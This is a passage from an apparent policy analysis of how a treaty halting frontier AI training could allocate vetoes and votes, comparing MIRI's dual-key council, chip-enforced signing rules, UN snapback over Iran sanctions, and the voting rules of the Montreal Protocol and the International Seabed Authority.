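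Under the earlier draft, the United States and China could both be outvoted. If all 15 members voted, eight of the ten elected members could raise the training limit over the objections of all five permanent members. Because only ten members had to be present, six votes might be enough. Oddly, exempting one medical model from the limit took two-thirds of the council, while raising the limit for everyone took a simple majority. Changing the treaty's purposes was far harder, because under Article XIV of *If Anyone Builds It* a single member's objection could stop an amendment. A proposal to raise the limit a thousandfold would probably have started an argument over whether the majority rule or the amendment rule applied.

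Scher and colleagues explain the smaller council partly by the balance of power and partly by speed, since fewer states would have to agree to a change. The claim about speed is doubtful, because the earlier draft forced a majority vote if the council could not reach consensus on an urgent change within 24 hours, whereas two rivals with vetoes have no deadline. The smaller council mainly makes Washington and Beijing more likely to sign.

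As the last column shows, disagreement would not always preserve the halt. The most important case is disagreement over lowering the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If this trend continued despite the ban on research, and one of the two governments refused for five years to lower the limit, a run of 10^24 FLOP could train a model that takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. That is more than the 10^26 that Schwab and colleagues use to identify a frontier developer. The Director-General could tighten the limit for only 30 days at a time, and only if the council tolerated it.

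Each government could also use its veto to protect itself. If a run in the United States showed dangerous abilities and the technical body ordered a pause, Washington could apparently veto the order. It could also block a short-notice inspection of an American site. Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. As a safeguard, they propose that the two states watch each other with their own satellites and spies and receive everything the technical body learns. This might reassure A and B, but E would have to trust them.

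### Keys built into chips

MIRI's keys are officials who can grant or refuse permission, but chips could also check the permission themselves. *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), describes an AI chip with a second, smaller processor beside it in a tamper-resistant case. This processor would control what the chip may do and might, for instance, block it from joining a training run above a given number of FLOP. The design is still a proposal, and nobody has built a version that rival governments trust.

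Each participating state holds a secret number, its private key, and every chip carries the matching public key. A state uses its private key to digitally sign new rules, and the chip uses the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the rules since. The chip installs the rules only if it finds enough valid signatures. If lifting a halt required both American and Chinese signatures, a company with only one could not simply go ahead, because its chips would still run the old rules.

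Aarne and Petrie's basic version requires every state in a small group of major states to sign any change to the rules. The alternative is a k-of-n rule, in which any k of the n signatures are enough. With five states and k set at four, the others could still change the rules if one state refused, but two refusals would block the change. In general, blocking a change takes n − k + 1 refusals, not n − k as Aarne and Petrie state.

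Aarne and Petrie expect powerful states to demand that every signature be necessary. If only k of n signatures were needed, the other states could act together against one state by slowing down a type of chip that only it uses, or by forcing it to share its technology. A state might still accept a k-of-n rule if it did not know whether it would be the one outvoted. The drawback of requiring every signature is that any approver can block a change, so the most risk-tolerant approver controls how strict the rules can become, and the most cautious one controls whether they can be relaxed.

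The rules also have to expire, or a chip's owner could avoid stricter rules by never installing them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rules last about three months, after which the chip locks unless it has received new rules or an extension. They would let a majority of the approvers extend the old rules, so that no single government could threaten to shut down every chip.

This solution does not work for a dual key, because a majority of two is two. If extending the rules requires both signatures, either government can disable the world's controlled chips by refusing to sign. If it requires only one, either government can keep the old rules in force by itself. For example, after both had agreed on a stricter limit, one could secretly extend the looser rules for some of its own data centres. With a third approver, any two can extend the rules, although those two could also combine against the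 third. Aarne and Petrie propose that chips prove which rules they are running, and that the devices holding the private keys be unable to sign conflicting versions.

Locked chips could instead fall back on basic rules that allow small computations and approved uses, such as running existing models. A refusal to sign would then stop new training without shutting down hospitals' AI systems. This is close to what a halt needs, but Aarne and Petrie think it would be very hard to build into early versions.

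They also discuss a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. After a serious accident, governments could forbid all large computations and then allow particular kinds one by one. A nervous state might be persuaded to join because no later vote could impose a surprise restriction. But the members also could not reverse a mistaken decision to resume, so a ratchet suits a halt only if they are very sure of each step.

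In the worst case for any of these systems, a government secretly learns how to break the controls on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign any repair and be the only state not bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement in which states check each other's behaviour would probably be more stable than one that relies on rules locked into chips, because a state that caught its rival cheating could respond at once. Chips made without the extra processor would need separate monitoring under either kind of agreement.

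### The argument for dual consent

The case for giving both states a key has three steps:

1. Only the United States and China can break a halt or enforce one.
2. Neither will accept a rule that lets other states outvote it.
3. Therefore members should be able to lift the halt only if both consent.

Whether only the United States and China could break a halt depends on the training limit. If the limit is near the frontier, the claim is roughly true, since the two countries are the only hosts of frontier developers by Schwab and colleagues' count. The claim is weakest under MIRI's draft, which relies on it most, because that draft sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, far below the frontier. A thousand H100s could reach that limit in about 12 days and would cost about $31 million at the prices Scher and colleagues quote, which dozens of governments and many companies could afford. A run just above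 the limit would probably not produce anything more capable than existing models, at least at first, so most of these violations would be less dangerous than an American or Chinese one.

The claim about enforcement is also only partly true. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement lists ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC among the main bottlenecks in the supply of AI chips, and neither company is based in the United States or China. Washington has considerable influence over both companies, much more than Beijing has. China would help mainly by restraining its own developers and not selling its own chips to states that broke the halt. Lifting the halt would not require the consent of Taiwan or of the Netherlands, ASML's home country.

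There is good evidence that both governments dislike being outvoted. Each has a veto in the UN Security Council, and the United States has kept its veto at the IMF since the Fund began. Their acceptance of equal votes on the IAEA's Board is weak evidence to the contrary, for the reason already given. The claim is a prediction about negotiations, and an AI disaster could change what both governments would accept.

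Even if both premises are true, they show only that neither state should be outvoted on resuming training. A treaty could give both a veto and still require the support of other members. MIRI's draft makes the consent of the United States and China sufficient as well as necessary, and its only argument for making it sufficient is the doubtful one about speed.

A veto over lifting the halt also does not help a government that considers the halt pointless, because the veto can only keep the halt in place. If either the United States or China wants to resume training, the other can block it.

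### Deadlock, collusion and latecomers

That problem is the most common objection to a dual key. The evidence might convince A, C, D and E that resumption is safe while B still refuses. B may be more cautious, or it may be behind in AI and prefer a halt that stops A from moving further ahead. It may also want something in return, such as an end to restrictions on chip exports.

Defenders can reply that resuming too early is a much worse mistake than halting too long. An unnecessary year of halt delays new medicines and profits, while a resumption that leads to loss of control may be impossible to reverse. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, and they see an advantage in rules that short-term pressure cannot easily loosen.

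This reply works only while the state that wants to resume is willing to stay. Aarne and Petrie model that choice as a race between two powers, and a simplified version shows the difficulty. Let the present balance of power be worth 1 to a state, winning the race 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe nothing. If the state that breaks the agreement first wins with probability w, and p is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, breaking out is worth:

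1.5 × w × (1 − p)

Staying is better for A whenever the risk, p, is above 1 − 1 ÷ (1.5 × w), where w is A's chance of winning. If w is 75 per cent, the threshold is about 11 per cent, close to the 10 per cent that Aarne and Petrie give. But if A's lead in compute raises w to 90 per cent, A should stay only if it thinks the risk is above 26 per cent. Once the evidence has persuaded A that training is safe, its estimate of the risk will be far below that, so A will leave and B's veto will fail when the two disagree. The model leaves out penalties for leaving, which MIRI's draft makes severe. But it is dangerous for two nuclear powers to rely on threats to bomb data centres instead of a decision rule.

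Splitting the decision to lift the halt into smaller ones would make deadlock less harmful. One of the two countries might refuse to end the halt but still allow a single closely watched run under the exemptions in MIRI's draft. The members could also agree in advance on tests that a model would have to pass, although either country could still dispute the results. In other designs, a veto restores a restriction instead of preventing its removal.

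Deadlock can also arise within a government. MIRI's draft requires the consent of states but does not specify which officials would give it. If American consent required the approval of Congress, it could take years, as the unfinished increase in IMF quotas shows. If the president could consent alone, a single US presidential election could determine global policy on the halt.

Another worry is that the United States and China will agree too easily. They could raise the training limit together, share the profits and leave others with part of the danger. The usual reply, that both would suffer from a catastrophe too and so have strong reason to avoid one, is persuasive for extinction, which would spare nobody. It is much less persuasive for mass unemployment or AI-controlled weapons, where the two could gain while others lost.

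Rivalry between the United States and China gives other countries some protection. Aarne and Petrie make this point about hardware. Each bloc could build its own processor into every chip, and the chip would run only if both processors gave the same answer. Other countries could trust such a chip as long as the two blocs did not collude. They could trust a two-member council on the same condition, but a joint decision to resume training for mutual benefit would be collusion.

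Aarne and Petrie suggest giving smaller states a key that they hold as a group. In the five-state example, C, D and E could hold a third key and turn it when any two of them agreed. Four of the 32 combinations of votes would then lift the halt, half as many as before. The small states could block a bad deal between A and B, but the third key would also add another way to deadlock.

The third difficulty is that other states could catch up over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both stopped without binding anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. They propose bringing in other states, controlling the supply of chips and using force if nothing else works. Even inside the agreement, a state could keep adding chips in monitored data centres. If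 C doubled its 4 units every year while B stood still, C would have 16 after two years, more than B, but would still not hold a key.

The council could admit C only if A and B both agreed, and both would be reluctant to give a key to the other's ally. Each new key would also make the halt harder to lift. If each holder independently agreed half the time, two holders would both agree a quarter of the time, three an eighth and four a sixteenth. If the council kept admitting rising powers, it would come to resemble the unanimous treaties that MIRI was trying to avoid, but if it admitted nobody, its list of privileged states would, like the NPT's, no longer match states' abilities.

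### Washington and Beijing in 2026

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its agreement in one step. In the path it sketches, the United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips at home. They then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs. After that, they test ways of verifying limits, negotiate a binding agreement and invite other countries to join.

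The two governments' steps so far correspond to a small part of this. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits AI training.

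Even the planned AI incident channel needs more work from both governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that they would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would be a likely trigger for using the channel. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, said the summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

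On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. Shared tests would be very important to a dual key, because two governments that measured danger differently would rarely agree that it had passed.

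Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to VOA, Bessent said on television afterwards that they had reached an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes it. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, without mentioning military limits (Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither side has explained how anyone would check compliance, and the United States has meanwhile tightened its rules on Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports. An oral understanding that the two governments describe differently is a poor basis for a treaty that requires each to trust the other's commitment.

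After the September summit, Trump refused to slow down, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). His administration relies on voluntary promises from AI companies, which have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and want an independent committee to hold its first meeting by 31 January (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026)). Such promises would give Washington little power to carry out its half of a halt.

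Beijing has been less explicit. In its public accounts of the September and November talks, it stresses human control and dialogue, and the news reports of the talks mention neither an offer to slow development nor a refusal. Xi has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation to set rules for all countries, while the United States rejects regulation of AI by international bodies (Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). A two-member council would fit poorly with that proposal, although a government can promote a universal organisation and still want a veto in it. Trump says that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)), which would be their fourth meeting of the year.

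## The reverse veto, when one state can restore a restriction

Under a dual key, either government can keep the halt in force by refusing to lift it, but once both have agreed to resume training, neither can restore the halt alone. Some rules let a single state restore a restriction that the members have already relaxed. The UN Security Council adopted such a rule for Iran in 2015.

### Sanctions on Iraq

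Ending a Security Council resolution requires another resolution, which needs nine votes in favour and no veto from any of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China). Any one of them can therefore block the lifting of sanctions that have no end date. The lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in 1993 (Galbraith, 2015, *Ending Security Council Resolutions*).

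The Council imposed a near-total trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. After the 1991 war, it made lifting the embargo depend mainly on Iraq's disarmament. Other members later wanted to relax the sanctions, but the United States could block this with its veto. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said Washington did not agree that the sanctions should end once Iraq complied on weapons. The Council lifted the embargo only in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had overthrown the government. American inspectors then concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The embargo had outlasted much of the danger by about 12 years, partly because Iraq had obstructed the inspectors who could have established this sooner.

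The Council has sometimes set time limits instead, as when it imposed certain sanctions on Liberia for one year in 2001. But a permanent member can then end the sanctions by vetoing their renewal. Caron proposed letting a large majority of the Council end a resolution without any veto. The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal instead chose a rule that gave individual states more power.

### How snapback works

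In July 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme and accept inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which ended six earlier sanctions resolutions once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken certain steps. The governments most worried about Iranian cheating could not be sure that the Council would vote for new sanctions later. The resolution therefore let any state in the deal bring back the old ones, through a process known as snapback:

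1. The state takes its complaint to the deal's own dispute procedure, which lasts up to 35 days unless the parties agree to extend it.
2. If the dispute continues, the state notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of the deal. This starts a 30-day clock.
3. A member of the Council proposes a resolution to continue the relief. If nobody has done so after ten days, the Council's president must, as Foreign Policy (2020) explained.
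4. If the Council adopts the resolution, the relief continues. If the resolution falls short of nine votes, or a permanent member vetoes it, the old sanctions return when the 30 days are up.

The state can also withdraw its complaint before the deadline, so it can use the 30 days to bargain.

In the third step, the Council votes on whether to continue the relief, so an American, British or French veto is enough to bring the sanctions back. A Russian or Chinese veto could protect Iran only if the vote were on restoring sanctions.

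Galbraith divides such a rule into who can act, what standard they must apply, and how long the change takes. Under Resolution 2231, any state in the deal can act on its own judgment, and the change takes 30 days. Galbraith considers this lawful, "though with little room to spare", and recommends more demanding conditions in most other cases. The main attraction of such a rule is that a hesitant government is more likely to accept a decision it can later undo by itself.

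### The American attempt of 2020

President Obama told Americans in August 2015 that "America can trigger snapback on our own", which Galbraith cites as evidence of the clause's domestic appeal. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, but his administration still tried to use the clause two years later.

The United States first asked the UN Security Council, in August 2020, to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was about to expire. Only the United States and the Dominican Republic voted in favour. Russia and China voted against, and the other 11 members abstained, including Britain, France and Germany. Opinio Juris' *Pompeo’s Attempt to “Snapback” UN Security Council Sanctions on Iran* (2020) points out that the Russian and Chinese votes did not count as vetoes, because the proposal had only two of the nine votes it needed.

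Washington then filed a snapback complaint on 20 August. Its lawyers argued, in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), that Resolution 2231 named the United States as a participant and so gave it a "fixed right" that it kept after leaving the deal. The resolution had no provision for a participant that left. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected the complaint, and the Council's president took no action on it. The United States declared the sanctions restored in September 2020, but almost no other government applied them, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

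The American reading of the text was not absurd, but nobody had the authority to decide whether it was correct. The right to act alone was useless once nearly everyone else denied that the United States still had it.

### The European complaint of 2025

Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, filed a complaint on 28 August 2025. France said that Iran had been breaking its commitments since 2019 and had by then exceeded every limit in the deal. The three countries filed when they did largely because the clause was to expire on 18 October 2025, and a complaint filed after 18 September might have come too late.

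The three governments offered to extend the resolution if Iran restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September, but the three governments judged it insufficient.

South Korea, as the Council's president, put the required resolution to a vote on 19 September. Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted to continue the relief, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief by six months failed by the same count. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 28 September.

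The relief had only four votes, so no permanent member needed to use its veto. The wording of the question still decided the outcome. Nine members opposed the relief, exactly the number needed to pass a resolution imposing new sanctions, but Russia or China would surely have vetoed such a resolution.

Russia, China and Iran denied that the sanctions had returned. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* quotes the Russian delegate as saying after the second vote, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". Russia called the Europeans themselves "chronic violators" of the deal. China blamed the American withdrawal, which it said had left Iran no choice but to reduce its compliance. A letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated also contained the procedural objection that the process had to start with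 a referral under the deal. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification. The Europeans had already begun the dispute procedure in January 2020, although the two sides disagreed about whether that still counted.

### What has followed in 2026

A year later, three of the five permanent members treated the sanctions as binding and two did not. Britain said in September 2026 that they remained "fully in force" for every UN member. The European Union had restored its matching measures in September 2025. Russia told the Council that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that Iran's nuclear programme was no longer on the Council's agenda (Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026)).

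It is hard to know how widely other states apply the sanctions, because the UN bodies that would monitor this are not functioning. In September the Council had still not agreed on a chair for the sanctions committee, and Russia and China had rejected all eight experts whom the UN Secretariat proposed for its monitoring panel. On 17 September they vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate, which had 11 votes in favour (The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026)). France said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one formed after Russia ended the UN's monitoring of North Korea in 2024 (NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026)).

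A single complaint could restore the sanctions, but monitoring them required new decisions, which any permanent member could veto. Drafters of an AI halt could avoid this gap by giving the inspectors a permanent mandate and budget that continue while training is legal, so that inspectors could start checking compliance with a restored halt without a vote.

### Three ways to write a veto into a halt

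In the five-state example, suppose each state has one vote, a simple majority decides, and A and B are key states with vetoes. A proposal passes only if A, B and at least one of the three small states support it, which happens in 7 of the 32 combinations of votes. The table shows how three designs would use this rule.

| Design | If nobody acts | What A or B can do alone | Combinations after which training is legal |
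|---|---|---|---|
| The halt lapses unless members renew it | Training becomes legal | End the halt | 25 |
| The halt stands until members lift it | The halt continues | Keep the halt | 7 |
| Training resumes, but A or B can restore the halt | Training continues | Bring back the halt | 7, after a complaint |

A veto preserves the default, so a halt that lapses unless renewed favours the key state most eager to train, while a halt that stands until lifted favours the more cautious one. If only B wants to keep the second kind of halt, it can keep it in place, as the United States did with the sanctions on Iraq, and A's only remaining option is to leave the treaty.

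The third design, modelled on snapback, offers a compromise between A and B. The first decision to resume takes only a simple majority, without vetoes, because A and B can each reverse it later. Suppose A, C, D and E vote to resume, and B goes along with a decision it would have refused to make permanent. If B later files a complaint, members vote within 30 days on whether training may continue, and B's vote against is enough to restore the halt.

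A single veto favours the restriction here too, but a cautious state now has to act to restore it. That state must publicly accuse someone and accept the blame for stopping everybody's work. Britain, France and Germany waited about six years after Iran began exceeding its nuclear limits before they moved to restore UN sanctions. A similar delay after AI training resumes could cover several generations of models.

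Adding key states would make permission to train much less secure. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of using its right to restore the halt in a given year, the chance that training stayed legal all year would be 81 per cent with two key states and 59 per cent with five. Few companies would build a data centre at that level of risk. Galbraith mentions requiring two permanent members to act together, which would make the right harder to use on a whim. In the example, if any two of the five states could restore the halt, A could not do it alone, but D and E could, with 6 of the 100 units of compute between them.

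### Who may complain

A treaty could prevent a repeat of the 2020 dispute by stating in one sentence that a state loses its right to restore the halt on the day its withdrawal takes effect. Russia's objection in 2025 is harder to address. If a state that has broken the treaty cannot complain, every complaint will be met with a counter-accusation, and somebody will have to investigate the accuser first. If such a state can complain, one that is secretly training its own model could stop its rivals. Making the right depend only on membership and punishing cheating separately would be simpler, because membership is easy to check.

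The right should also not expire while the danger lasts. As the Europeans' deadline approached, they had to choose between using the clause and losing it. If B's right ended five years after resumption, B would have a reason to restore the halt in the fifth year even if it was only slightly worried.

### Agreement on the facts

Resolution 2231 required only that the complaining state believe there had been a serious breach. This kept the process fast, but other governments could reject the complaint's basis. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could no longer verify what had become of Iran's enriched uranium. Their last estimate of the most highly enriched part was 440.9 kilograms, a short technical step from weapons grade. The IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, and the next day Russia and China were opposing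 efforts to revive the sanctions committee (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

Disagreement about the facts would do more damage to an AI halt than to sanctions on Iran. Those sanctions can still hurt Iran when Russia and China ignore them, because other countries' banks and ports apply them. A restored halt would work only if the states with the most compute obeyed it. If A decided that B's complaint was baseless, A could go on training with its 75 units, and the agreement would effectively be over.

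The Council has sometimes tied a change to a fact that is easy to establish. In 1995 it decided that certain sanctions on the former Yugoslavia would end once the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace accords. A halt treaty could similarly restore the restriction when inspectors confirm that a developer has exceeded a new, higher training limit, refused an inspection or released a model that failed an agreed test. A would have more trouble dismissing such a finding than B's opinion.

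Such a list would miss dangers the drafters did not foresee, and an unforeseen ability in a new model is one of the main reasons to want a way to restore restrictions. The treaty could let a key state suspend training for a few weeks on its own judgement, and require the inspectors' confirmation before the suspension became a halt. The hardest cases, where experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous, would still go to a vote.

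### What a restored halt could not undo

Restored sanctions stop future trade, and a restored halt would stop future training, but any model that developers had finished in the meantime would still exist. They could delete it, but nobody could be sure that they had deleted every copy, since even a very large model fits on a few ordinary disks. If they had published its parameters, nobody could control it. Resolution 2231 exempted contracts that companies had signed with Iran during the sanctions relief from restored sanctions, and a treaty that copied this protection would make the new models legal.

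Snapback's timetable would make this worse. A company with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed could complete a run of about 10^26 FLOP in the 30 days between complaint and restoration, enough to qualify as a frontier developer by Schwab and colleagues' measure. Adding the 35-day dispute procedure would let it complete more than twice as much. Galbraith warns that countries permitted to use military force might similarly escalate sharply once they knew the permission would end in 60 days. An AI developer would have the same incentive to rush, so the treaty would need to stop large runs as soon as a state complained.

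But an immediate stop would give the faster state another advantage. Suppose that A and B start identical training runs on the day of resumption, each using all its compute. A finishes in a month, while B needs five. If A files a complaint the day it finishes and all training stops, A has a new model and B has completed a fifth of its run. A can then vote against continued training, and the reverse veto, which seems to favour caution, would protect A's lead by restoring the halt.

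Drafters could reduce this temptation by requiring every new model to stay under joint seal for a trial period. Developers could test a sealed model under supervision but not sell it, copy it or use it for further research. If either key state restored the halt during the trial, all the new models would stay sealed, including the complaining state's own. A would then gain little by complaining early. MacAskill's plan to divide a model's parameters among several governments could provide the seal, although nobody has tried it at the scale required.

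A seal would not cover what the developers had learned. Researchers who had seen a training method succeed would still know which data, settings and algorithms to use after the restriction returned. A state that broke the restriction could then repeat the run with fewer failed experiments and probably less compute. Restoring only the old training limit would therefore leave a weaker halt than the one the members had lifted, so they would need to set a lower limit.

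## Separate majorities of states with compute and states without

Dual keys and reverse vetoes mainly protect the strongest states. A treaty could also protect weaker states by dividing its members into two groups and requiring a majority in each before anyone may resume training. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a similar rule. Its negotiators first tried a rule much closer to compute-weighted voting but dropped it within three years.

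### How the Montreal Protocol stopped weighing votes by consumption

The Protocol limits how much each party may produce and consume of certain chemicals, at first mainly CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The parties can change the limits by "adjustments", which bind every party, including those that voted against them. Under the 1987 text, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the chemicals. A state that consumed more therefore had more weight in this second count.

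The 1987 text provided for a vote on lifting a restriction. It required the parties to cut CFCs to half of their 1986 level "unless the Parties decide otherwise". According to EUR-Lex's *Montreal Protocol*, that decision needed two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption. This was a larger share of consumption than an ordinary adjustment needed, and it meant that parties with slightly over a third of consumption could keep the cut in place. The parties never used this clause, because in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

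The parties to the Montreal Protocol dropped the consumption test at a meeting in London in 1990. An adjustment still needs two-thirds of the parties voting, but under UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990), these must include a majority of the developing countries that qualify for special treatment under Article 5 and a majority of all the other parties.

The old rule had given developing countries little weight because they used few of the chemicals, but their future use mattered a great deal to the ozone layer. Article 5 covered developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person per year, and let them delay their cuts for ten years as long as they stayed below that level. China, with about 1.1 billion people, could have consumed some 340,000 tonnes a year within this allowance, roughly as much as the United States consumed in 1986. China and India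 joined the Protocol soon after the London meeting, which promised them money as well as an equal say.

The amendment states that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" finance and technology from the richer parties. If the money does not arrive, a developing country can notify the other parties that it cannot meet its obligations, and they must meet to consider its case before starting proceedings against it.

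A weight based on consumption would also have stopped making sense over time. Rich countries had to cut first, so within a decade most of the remaining consumption would have been in developing countries, which would then have controlled the second count. Once everyone had complied, there would have been no consumption left to count. A weight based on compute holdings would last longer under a halt that let people keep using their chips, but it would have the same problem under a treaty that made states give chips up.

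The Montreal Protocol allows a vote only "as a last resort", after the parties have exhausted all efforts at consensus. The parties adopted adjustments at their meetings of 1990, 1992, 1995 and 1997, among others, and as far as is known they have never voted on one, so the London rule has not been tested in an open dispute. The rule may have influenced the bargaining, much as Leech argues the IMF's voting weights do, but the parties had other reasons to agree. Chemical companies developed affordable substitutes, and richer countries paid much of the poorer countries' cost of switching. An AI halt might include similar payments, but a frontier training run has no obvious substitute.

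### Equal seats and double counts

The payments go through the Multilateral Fund, which the London meeting created. Seven developing and seven other countries sit on its Executive Committee, and the chair alternates between the groups each year. The committee sets the criteria for grants, draws up the budget and approves the larger projects. Under UNEP's *Terms of reference for the Executive Committee*, it decides by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group. According to UNEP's *Executive Committee*, this keeps either donors or recipients from dominating the Fund.

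If all 14 members vote, two-thirds is ten votes. A proposal backed by seven donors and three recipients would reach ten but still fail, because only three of the seven recipients supported it. Four members of the same group can therefore block any decision, while blocking takes five members if they come from both groups. Requiring both majorities makes only this small difference, because the two-thirds rule already means that neither group can pass a proposal without votes from the other.

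The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, combines one vote per state with votes based on financial contributions. It began as a pilot programme at the World Bank, where members' votes follow their share of the capital. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025), developing countries called for more democratic decision-making, and governments restructured the GEF in 1994. Its 32-member Council has 16 seats for developing countries, 14 for developed countries, and two for central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union.

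The Global Environment Facility's Council normally decides by consensus, but any member can demand a vote if consensus seems impossible. A proposal then needs the support of 60 per cent of all participating states and of states that made 60 per cent of all contributions. Both percentages are of the total, as with the IMF's higher majorities. Under the GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), contributions include everything each state has ever given. A large early donor would therefore keep much of its weight even if it stopped paying, and a new donor would gain weight slowly. A halt treaty that counted all the computation states had ever used for training would similarly favour the early leaders.

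Even if two groups have equal vote totals, a decision can pass without both agreeing. The World Bank's agency for insuring foreign investments gives developed and developing countries equal votes overall, according to Forethought. Suppose A and B shared 50 votes in proportion to their compute, and C, D and E shared another 50. A would have 41.7 votes, so under a simple majority it could lift the halt with the support of any one small state, even if B and the other two opposed it.

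### Chambers at the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority, which has more than 170 members, regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Its 36-member Council represents five groups, listed in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026): large consumers or importers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining, large exporters, developing countries with special interests, and members chosen to balance the world's regions. In a vote, each of the first three groups is a chamber of four members, and the developing countries in the other two groups form a fourth.

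The Council seeks consensus first. If that fails, a substantive decision needs two-thirds of the votes, and a majority in any one chamber can block it, according to the 1994 agreement on the Authority's rules, which ChanRobles Virtual Law Library reproduces. This protects each chamber less than the Montreal rule does, because an evenly split chamber cannot block a decision.

The 1994 agreement reverses the rule for mining applications. If a commission of experts recommends approving an application, the Council can reject it only with two-thirds of the votes and a majority in every chamber. Two members of a four-member chamber could prevent this (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2023), even if all 34 other members voted to reject the application. If the Council does not decide, the application normally counts as approved after 60 days.

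This rule became urgent in 2021, when Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a mining company, triggered another clause. That clause gave the Council two years to finish its mining rules, after which it had to consider applications anyway and "provisionally approve" them (quoted by IISD). The Council had not finished the rules when the deadline passed in July 2023.

Pew traced the voting rule to negotiations in 1992, when governments assumed that the Council would have published criteria and wanted to prevent it from refusing an applicant that met them. In March 2023 the Council declared that nobody should mine commercially without rules, and that the experts did not have to recommend either approval or rejection. Germany and the Netherlands proposed going further by instructing the experts to report without recommending approval. Nine states, including China, Japan, Norway and Nauru,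 raised concerns about departing from the usual procedure.

By the end of July 2026, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or precautionary pause, but the Authority had adopted neither. In July 2025 its Assembly, in which every member has a seat, again failed to agree that a general environmental policy was needed. Some opponents argued that the Assembly should act only on a recommendation from the Council, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–25 July 2025* (2025). The mining rules require consensus in the Council. Members have been working on them since 2014, and in July 2026 they postponed further talks until March 2027, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). So far, the lack of finished rules has done more to delay mining than any vote has.

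The United States has never joined. The 1994 agreement, meant to win over industrialised countries, reserved a Council seat for the state that then had the largest economy, the United States. Forethought suggests weighted voting would have been needed to bring it in. This is probably too simple, because the American government signed the agreement but the Senate never approved it.

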